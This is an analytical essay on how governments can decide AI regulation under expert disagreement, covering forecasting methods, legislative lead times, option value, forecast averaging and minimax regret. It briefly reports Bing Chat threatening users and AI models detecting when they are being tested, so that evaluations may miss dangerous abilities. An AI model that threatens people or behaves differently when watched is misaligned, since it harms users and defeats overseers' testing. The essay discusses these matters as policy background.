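Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for being close to the truth, another could win money for being close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of possible outcomes. The experiment shows that predicting a skilled panel can motivate people as well as predicting events does, but not that the panel would be right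 about something eighty years away.

Their other study shows how a panel can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or policy combinations would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams had read much the same models and news, so a mistake in those sources could mislead both.

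The study also shows how reciprocal scoring could help a government judge a policy's effects. Ordinary conditional forecasts are a poor guide to those effects. If lawmakers pass strict AI laws only after something alarming happens, catastrophe may be more likely in futures with such a law even if the law helps. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. No later event can fully resolve such a question, because nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice.

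Reciprocal scoring measures agreement among skilled people. A decision-maker could use it to compare several safety measures, ideally alongside other evidence, but it gives much less reason to trust a panel's estimate of the overall risk. Later research supported the COVID-19 teams' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but only weakly supported the three-week stay-at-home order they had ranked as the best single measure.

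### Letting a later panel decide

Organisers can also have people judge the outcome afterwards. The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. This is safer than relying on a single judge, as the 2022 tournament did with Nick Bostrom. The panellists also have an advantage over the teams in reciprocal scoring, because they vote after seeing what AI can do.

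The forecast then covers both what AI will do and how the panel will describe it. Someone might expect AGI in 2040 but think panellists will argue about the definition until 2050. The panel also has to last until a majority agrees. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gave only a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, and the institute has planned for at least three years of surveys. Future organisers might have to choose new panellists, and their choice could affect the result.

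People easily mistake a predicted share of a panel's votes for the probability of an outcome, as LEAP's researchers did when they reported such a share as the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" and gives that answer a 95% chance of being the most common choice. If it doesn't happen, she still expects 15% to choose "rapid" and gives it a 5% chance of being the most common choice.

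| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 20% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30% |

Even the last answer depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP uses squared errors, so her best answer is the average, 30%. If the organisers scored the distance from the true share instead, her best answer would be 15%, the result she thinks most likely. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 30% of the panel to misjudge it, would also answer 30%.

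The institute's corrected description of the answers is accurate, but it can't show which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress. The institute's researchers defended the format because they can score the answers in 2030 and because they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. They added that their main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both defences are reasonable, but a government that wants to know how likely rapid progress is would do better to ask for that probability directly and use the panel question as a supplement.

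A panel verdict measures informed agreement after the event. It is useful for a term such as "AGI", which no instrument can measure, provided most informed people would recognise AGI when they saw it. No panel could vote on human extinction, but one could judge whether a smaller incident had come close to disaster. Tetlock's team tried something similar in 2022, when they asked colleagues which events of the previous 25 years could plausibly have gone differently. The only possibility that stood out was that Iran might have built a nuclear weapon. When the team counted this as having happened, the proliferation experts' lead grew slightly. If panels judged AI incidents this way, forecasters could be scored on near misses, though people who disagree about AI risk would probably also disagree about how near each miss had been.

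## When decisions fall due, and what it is worth to wait

A government can use new evidence about AI only if it arrives before the decision is due. Ana and Ben knew the date of their wedding, so they could find their deadline by subtracting the ten days a tent takes to arrive:

decision deadline = date of the event − lead time of the measure

Nobody knows when the important events in AI will happen, so a government needs a separate deadline for each date it takes seriously. Lead times are easier to find because many are written into law.

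### How long the available measures take

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

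Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The discussion draft, by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research.

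Most of these measures would start 18 months after the law passes. The main exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which would start almost at once. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes this power in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the evaluators also start only after 18 months, the secretary will have to judge emergencies without them until then.

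The time a bill takes to pass is also part of the lead time. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three Senate proposals, including a ban on superintelligence, had no timetable for a vote. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

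The European Union's AI Act has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies worried about that date because too few technical standards and guidelines were ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

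The EU therefore postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, about six and a half years after the original proposal. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the European Commission gives a start date of 2 August 2028. Even the postponement took about seven months to become law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the postponement's adoption to 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the duties would have begun.

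Governments can move faster when they don't need a new law. In early December 2026, the White House's SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Companies decide within weeks whether to release a finished model, and outside testers have to do their work in that time.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require companies to submit models for testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test would matter only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major model. Recruiting and training staff takes much longer than a few weeks, so the real decision deadline may be when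 CAISI's budget is set.

### Deadlines for events between 2027 and 2040

The table takes 2027 from the AI Futures Project's forecast, 2028 from Kokotajlo's, 2030 from Patel's and 2035 from the latest of the *AI 2027* authors' medians, all described earlier. Even 2040 is ten years before the median date that LEAP's experts gave for AGI. The table allows one month for a release decision and a year for Congress to pass a bill, though Congress may take longer.

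| If the event comes at the end of | Decide whether to release a model by | Pass a law with an 18-month delay by | Introduce that law by | Propose a law on the EU's timetable by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | November 2027 | June 2026 (missed) | June 2025 (missed) | Mid-2021 (missed) |
| 2028 | November 2028 | June 2027 | June 2026 (missed) | Mid-2022 (missed) |
| 2030 | November 2030 | June 2029 | June 2028 | Mid-2024 (missed) |
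| 2035 | November 2035 | June 2034 | June 2033 | Mid-2029 |
| 2040 | November 2040 | June 2039 | June 2038 | Mid-2034 |

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the main measures of the SAFE AI Act will come too late whatever Congress does now. Only faster measures could still help, such as emergency orders, outside audits and companies' own decisions to hold back a model. If it happens at the end of 2028 instead, Congress would have to pass the law by June 2027 for its main measures to come in time. But if AI progress at Anthropic doubled in pace again, METR could probably not confirm it until late 2027, so the evidence that might persuade a hesitant senator would arrive about six months after that deadline. A senator who expects nothing dramatic before 2040 can watch for another decade. Two legislators who agree on every clause of a law could therefore still disagree about whether to pass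 it now, because they expect different dates.

A deadline is rarely all or nothing, because the event could happen at any time. Suppose again that Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is spread evenly over the 25 months from December 2026. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of it would start in June 2028 and cover the last seven of those months, or 5.6 of the 20 percentage points. If Kokotajlo's 50% chance is spread the same way, the law would cover 14 of the 50 points. Each month of delay would leave another 0.8 points uncovered on Erdil's estimate and 2 on Kokotajlo's. The 5.6 and 14 points overstate the law's coverage, since a new regulator needs time to become effective and Kokotajlo expects much of the danger to come in 2027.

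### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including people who disagree strongly about AI's future. Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the writing group included his co-author Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. The contributors could agree on the dilemma partly because the report recommends no particular policy.

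David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by the risk of their uses. Large language models don't fit that scheme well because people can use the same model for almost anything. The Council and Parliament therefore had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would have had to reopen it almost immediately. Finishing in 2024 let it respond to ChatGPT, but by then hundreds of millions of people were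 using such systems.

Collingridge worried that control would become expensive. Bengio and colleagues' dilemma has an extra difficulty, because some people expect AI to reach a point after which control is impossible.

### Does asking for evidence delay it?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments which insist on strong evidence before they regulate can make that evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of it and often have no duty to publish it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers internally, because a court might later read what their engineers wrote.

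Casper and colleagues add that a good record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Like 25 years without a nuclear attack, nine safe launches were only weak evidence of safety.

Their third argument is historical. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries facing regulation kept asking for more research. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the original article didn't list.

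This history is a good reason to check who is asking for delay. It is weaker evidence on whether delay is wrong in a particular case, because the list contains only warnings that turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the false alarms and what people lost by acting on them.

Critics of early regulation think those costs are substantial. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large AI models, he said rules should rest on empirical evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody has the past data needed to calibrate a probability of catastrophe from AGI, so governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

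The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, offers the EU as an example of the harm. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its 2026 amendment was mostly cosmetic, so the EU "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, a bad rule survived even after its defects had become obvious, which is the danger of entrenching a measure too early. The case also shows that a rule can be premature for a practical reason, since companies can't easily comply with a duty until the standards that explain it are finished.

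Both sides can accept that the more committal a measure is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. The 2024 call for a high standard of evidence applied only to "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with AI. They object to postponing rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register large models or document their risks, because these cost relatively little and produce the missing evidence. A developer would reply that such requirements lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that legislators would still have to decide on a ban, and would do so with better information. The two sides still disagree about how committal each measure is, which depends largely on whether anybody could undo it.

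### Option value

In 1974, economists worked out how much it can be worth to avoid an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently analysed projects that destroy something irreplaceable.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 10 but flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or 18, and a survey will soon show which. On average the valley is worth 9, so building the dam now has an expected gain of 1, and a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours it. But if the government waits for the survey, it can build only if the valley turns out to be worthless. Even if the delay cuts the dam's benefits to 8, waiting has an expected gain of 4, half of 8. The difference of 3 is the *option value*, the gain from keeping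 a choice open until more is known. It arises because the government can build the dam later but can't restore the valley, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

People often use this reasoning to support caution about AI. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) can't take them back, and nobody can reverse human extinction. On this view, building the technology is like building the dam, so a government should hold back until it knows more.

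But precautions can be irreversible too. A company can't recover the money it spends on complying with a rule that later proves pointless. If a country halts its AI research, some researchers will leave and may not return, and if the halt delays a new drug, the deaths of patients who needed it are permanent. By this argument, the strict rule resembles the dam, and the government should wait before imposing it. Climate policy has long had the same problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the money a country spends on replacing a power station early can't be recovered.

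Whether a government should act or wait therefore depends not only on irreversibility but also on how large each permanent loss would be, how much the government would learn by waiting, and whether it would do anything different as a result. If the dam's builders would go ahead whatever the survey found, they would gain nothing by waiting for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. A government that takes the precaution now halves the chance of catastrophe, while one that waits a year cuts it by only a quarter, because some of the damage is harder to prevent by then. Call a world dangerous if the catastrophe will happen unless somebody acts, and let *p* be the probability that the world is dangerous. During the year, a warning appears in 60% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones, so it is six times as likely in a dangerous world.

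The government has three sensible plans:

| Plan | Expected cost of the precaution | Expected cost of catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100*p* | 100*p* |
| Wait, and act only after a warning | 0.1 + 0.5*p* | 85*p* | 0.1 + 85.5*p* |
| Act now | 1 | 50*p* | 1 + 50*p* |

In the middle row, the government pays for the precaution only if the warning appears, which has a probability of 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.5*p*. In a dangerous world, the warning has a 60% chance of appearing, in which case late action leaves 75% of the risk. In the other 40% of cases, no warning appears and all of the risk remains. Since 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85, the expected cost of catastrophe is 85*p*.

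Waiting is better than doing nothing when 0.1 + 85.5*p* is less than 100*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 0.7%. Acting now is better than waiting when 1 + 50*p* is less than 0.1 + 85.5*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 2.5%. The government should therefore do nothing below 0.7%, wait for the warning between 0.7% and 2.5%, and act at once above 2.5%.

| Probability that the world is dangerous | Do nothing | Wait for the warning | Act now | Best plan |
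|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.06 | Do nothing |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.50 | Wait |
| 2% | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.00 | Wait |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.38 | 3.50 | Act now |
| 20% | 20.00 | 17.20 | 11.00 | Act now |

The first and last rows use the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Neither group gains by waiting, because the warning wouldn't change what either should do. A warning would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.7%. Late action would then save an expected 0.18 for a cost of 1, so the sceptic still shouldn't act. If no warning came, the concerned person's estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. Late action would save an expected 2.5 for a cost of 1, so that person would still act, but a year late and with less benefit.

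The sceptic, however, loses nothing by waiting a year, having had no plans to act. But if the worried person acts a year late whatever happens, the expected total rises from 11 to 16, a loss of five times the cost of the precaution. Even where waiting is the best plan, it saves at most 0.19 (at 2%), about a fifth of the precaution's cost.

### Better warnings, costlier delays

The thresholds depend on the invented numbers. Each row below changes one feature of the example and leaves the rest alone.

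| Change to the example | Do nothing below | Act now above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| The warning appears in every dangerous world and no safe one | 0% | 3.8% |
| The warning appears in 40% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones | 2% | 2% (waiting is never best) |
| Late action cuts the risk by 40% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Late action cuts the risk by 10% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The catastrophe costs 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.26% |
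| The catastrophe costs 10 | 10% | 22.5% |

A perfect warning makes waiting worthwhile for the sceptic, who can ignore the danger until it appears and then act with certainty. It still doesn't help anyone who puts the risk above 3.8%, because they would learn the truth too late to use the more effective measure.

Real warnings about AI are probably closer to the weak one in the table. Yael's forecasts for the best near-term question in the 2023 collaboration imply that an evaluator would report dangerous capabilities in about 42% of cases that end in catastrophe and 28% of those that don't. The report is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. Blake's forecasts imply a ratio of about 1.1. If the warning is as weak as Yael's and the other numbers are unchanged, no probability of danger would justify waiting for it. Warnings may also be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues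 report that AI models now detect more often that they are being tested, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

The loss from delay depends on the deadline. In this example, waiting is never the best plan if late action would cut the risk by less than about 9%. That is the case with the SAFE AI Act for a government that expects an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028. If Congress waits a year and passes the Act in December 2027, most of its measures will start in June 2029, after the expected explosion. A government that expects the explosion in 2040 would lose almost nothing by waiting the same year, and should usually wait if it expects to learn anything useful.

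The last two rows vary how bad the catastrophe is relative to the cost of preventing it. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the sceptic, at 0.12%, should wait for the warning, but should act now if the measure is cheaper still. If it is only ten times as bad, even the worried person, at 20%, should wait for the warning before paying. A requirement to report accidents is a cheap measure, closer to the first case. A worldwide halt to advanced AI is much more expensive, though anyone who counts the lives of all future generations would consider extinction far more than ten times as bad as the halt.

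The example also assumes that a government can't reverse its decision once it has acted. Suppose instead that it can cancel the precaution after a year if no warning appears. If it cancels, it will have paid only 0.2 of the total cost of 1, but it loses all the protection. The expected total for this plan is 0.28 + 70.4*p*, which makes it the best choice when *p* is between about 1.2% and 3.5%. At 2%, the expected total is 1.69, compared with 1.81 for waiting and 2 for a permanent measure. When a precaution is easier to reverse than the harm, acting first and reconsidering later keeps more options open than waiting does.

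A law with a long lead time partly works like this. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, companies would not face most of its duties until mid-2028, and Congress could repeal or postpone them before then if the danger seemed smaller. The EU similarly postponed its high-risk duties less than five weeks before they were due. However, companies start spending on compliance long before a law takes effect, and repeal needs a majority that may not exist. Still, Congress could use those 18 months to gather evidence. If it waits for the evidence before passing the law, the 18 months will start only afterwards.

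## How to choose while experts still disagree

Under the invented payoffs in the previous section, a sceptic who puts the chance of a dangerous world at 0.12% should do nothing, while a worried person who puts it at 20% should take the precaution now. A minister who has listened to both still has to make a single decision.

### Averaging the forecasts

The minister could combine the two forecasts. The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied. The odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the combined odds are about 0.0173, a probability of 1.7%. In the example, acting now is the best plan if the probability is above 2.5%, and waiting for a warning is best between 0.7% and 2.5%. The minister should therefore act now if she uses the arithmetic mean, but wait for a warning if she uses the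 geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice when one expert is right, the other is wrong, and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean is about one in a million, which makes the bridge sound safe to cross. But if there is an even chance that the first engineer is right, the chance of collapse is 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a milder case where two experts say 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%.

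The geometric mean makes more sense when each expert has some of the evidence. On resolved ordinary forecasting questions, it has tended to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean. It also gives the same answer whether the minister combines the forecasts before or after the experts update on news. Suppose the warning in the example appears, and it is six times as likely to appear in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The two experts move to 60% and 0.7%, and the geometric mean of their new odds gives 9.4%, the same as updating the combined 1.7%. The arithmetic mean gives 30% if the experts update first and 40% if the minister combines first.

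That inconsistency can arise without anyone making a mistake. The worried expert had given the warning a 20% chance of appearing, and the sceptic 10%. If it appears, a minister who had trusted both equally should now trust the worried expert twice as much as the sceptic, which raises the 30% to 40%.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low forecasts, and the arithmetic mean to high ones. Claire, from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001%. If she replaces the typical sceptic, the arithmetic mean stays at 10%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.7% to 0.0016%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts thought. With the arithmetic mean, one worried expert on a panel with seven typical sceptics is enough to justify acting now. With the geometric mean, worried experts would need to make up about 58%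 of the panel, so under either method whoever chooses the panel can determine the policy.

The two groups in the 2023 project had studied each other's arguments and still disagreed about where to start, so they seem more like the two engineers than like people who each have half the evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean. But nobody can check which average is more accurate for catastrophes, so a minister should calculate both and see whether the choice matters.

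Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on such estimates, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. This is a good reason to distrust a precise average, but the minister still can't avoid the question, because doing nothing means acting as if the chance were below 0.7%.

### Deferring to one group

She could instead trust one group completely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. Each group lacks the other's expertise. An analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive could not distinguish experts' predictions from other people's.

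Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated short-run progress on AI benchmarks more than any other group did. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it. This gives a minister some reason to give AI specialists more weight on what models will soon be able to do. The 2022 tournament gives her no similar reason to follow them on extinction, because participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

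The minister would lose more by wrongly trusting the sceptics than by wrongly trusting the worried group. If she follows the sceptics and does nothing, but 20% was the right estimate, her expected cost is 20 instead of 11, a loss of 9. If she follows the worried group and acts, but 0.12% was right, she loses 0.94. She would therefore need to be about 90% sure that the sceptics were right to choose their plan over the worried group's. The difference is this large because the precaution costs only 1. If it cost 10, even the worried group would see no net benefit in acting now over doing nothing, and she would lose 9.94 by following them if the sceptics were right.

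### Choosing the smallest regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage described *minimax regret*, a rule that needs no probabilities. For each possible world, the minister calculates each plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it would turn out than the best plan for that world. She then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Cost in a dangerous world | Cost in a safe world | Regret in a dangerous world | Regret in a safe world | Largest regret |
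|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Wait for the warning | 85.6 | 0.1 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 34.6 |
| Act now | 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By this rule she should act now, since the worst that can happen is that she wastes the price of the precaution.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio propose the rule for climate policy in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, because a government can use it without deciding how much weight each climate model deserves. In Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), Manski complains that both sides of the climate debate claim "a certainty that the underlying science cannot honestly support". He would rather treat climate policy as a kind of insurance.

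The main objection to this rule is that some dangers are too unlikely to insure against, yet the regrets in the table would be the same even if the chance of a dangerous world were one in a billion. With these payoffs, a minister who follows the rule should act now even if the precaution costs almost 25, a quarter as much as the catastrophe. Comparing expected costs would justify that precaution only if the chance of danger were about 50%.

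The rule's recommendation can also change when the minister considers a remote danger of acting, even if nobody has assigned that danger a probability. Suppose she adds a third possible world, in which AI is safe but the precaution itself leads to a disaster costing 100, such as a permanent tyranny. In that world, acting now would have a regret of 101 and waiting a regret of about 10. The largest regrets are now 49 for doing nothing, 34.6 for waiting and 101 for acting, so under the rule she should wait instead of acting now.

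Two writers made this kind of argument in November 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace sees little risk that people would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time after a pause, while wolajacy expects investors to lose interest and progress to be hard to revive.

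A minister can limit the problem by considering only the forecasts her experts hold. If the right estimate is either 0.12% or 20%, the largest regrets are 0.94 for acting now, 6.2 for waiting and 9 for doing nothing. She should still act, and the result no longer depends on a one-in-a-billion danger that no expert believes in. But she has to decide who counts as an expert.

### Testing each plan in many futures

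*Robust decision making* is a method for finding plans that work reasonably well whoever turns out to be right. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, the people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Next, they look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Finally, everyone compares ways to fix the weaknesses and decides which are worth the cost, repeating the process if necessary.

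A water agency in southern California used the method on its 25-year plan, which relied heavily on groundwater and recycled water. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. These failures generally occurred only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected. Checking supply every five years, and correcting the plan if the shortfall grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also added some recycling and water storage straight away, which reduced them to 25. Customers who doubted climate change also supported the result.

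Suppose the minister applies the method to the precaution example by testing all 27 combinations of three probabilities of danger (0.12%, 2% and 20%), three prices for the precaution (0.1, 1 and 10) and three values for how much late action reduces the risk (10%, 25% and 40%). A plan fails a case if its expected total cost exceeds that of the best of the three original plans by more than 2.

| Plan | Failures in 27 cases | Where it fails |
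|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7 | At 20% danger, if the precaution costs 0.1 or 1, or if it costs 10 and late action works well |
| Wait for the warning | 6 | At 20% danger, if the precaution costs 0.1 or 1 |
| Act now | 7 | If the precaution costs 10, and either danger is at most 2% or late action works well |
| Act now if the precaution costs 0.1 or 1, and wait if it costs 10 | 0 | Nowhere |

The last plan relies only on the price, which the minister can estimate much better than the danger, so she can adopt it without deciding which experts are right.

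Waiting's perfect score depends on the cases she chose. If she adds a 50% chance of danger, waiting fails whenever the precaution costs 10. So she has to decide whether 50% is plausible enough to include, which is much of what the experts were arguing about. Counting failures also doesn't give the probability of failure, since some cases may be far more likely than others. Running the model thousands of times won't correct for anything important it leaves out.

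AI policy has so far made little use of exploratory computer modeling. The proposal *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends it, but its author knows of nobody applying it to AI governance. The proposal also notes that AI developers and governments keep secrets, so signs that a plan needs changing may appear too late to act on.

Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea without a model. They recommend international forums, technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems, all of which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives early. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before helping workers, but they need to build retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance years beforehand.

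### Measures that both camps support

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* reached a similar list by negotiation, in a joint statement published in Asterisk. Besides the measures described earlier, such as audits and whistleblower protection, the list includes legal protection for independent safety researchers and detailed reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe. It also includes treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and keeping current AIs from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that using AI more widely in the economy is generally good.

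The *AI 2027* camp wants information from AI companies because it could reveal that an intelligence explosion has begun, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it so that society can respond to more ordinary harms. The two camps may also mean different things by openness. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", which goes far beyond a safety report.

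The sceptic and the worried person can agree on low-cost measures but not on costlier ones. A measure that halves the chance of a catastrophe costing 100 is worth up to 50 times the probability of danger. The sceptic, who puts that probability at 0.12%, should pay at most 0.06 for it, and the worried person, who puts it at 20%, should pay up to 10. Both should support the measure if it costs less than 0.06, and they will disagree if it costs between 0.06 and 10. Audits may well be cheap enough for both to support, but a pause in AI development is too expensive for the sceptic.

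The AI Futures Project now proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks slowing down in the United States alone would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China refuses a deal, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to control the pace of development, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

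Critics also expect a pause to cause harm. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". If he is right, a pause would reduce people's freedom, and better evidence about AI risk wouldn't change that.

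Some measures would keep a pause possible and require little sacrifice. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about pausing now, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed later.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think a pause or a system of licences would be too expensive and would also make many risks worse by limiting who can obtain powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. If only a few companies can build advanced models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it, and few outsiders have the access they need to study its safety. A compromise between the camps is therefore hard to find. Encouraging developers to publish their models would spread power more widely, but it could also release an AI that nobody can control.

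The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors *resilience*, which means improving society's capacity to cope with harm wherever it comes from. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. They could also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would help against any bioterrorist, whether or not they used AI.

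They argue, in part, that restrictions on AI won't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to preserve even that lead would need ever stricter controls on what companies and researchers may publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat those controls, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

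They accept some restrictions but require stronger justification for measures that respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They agree that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

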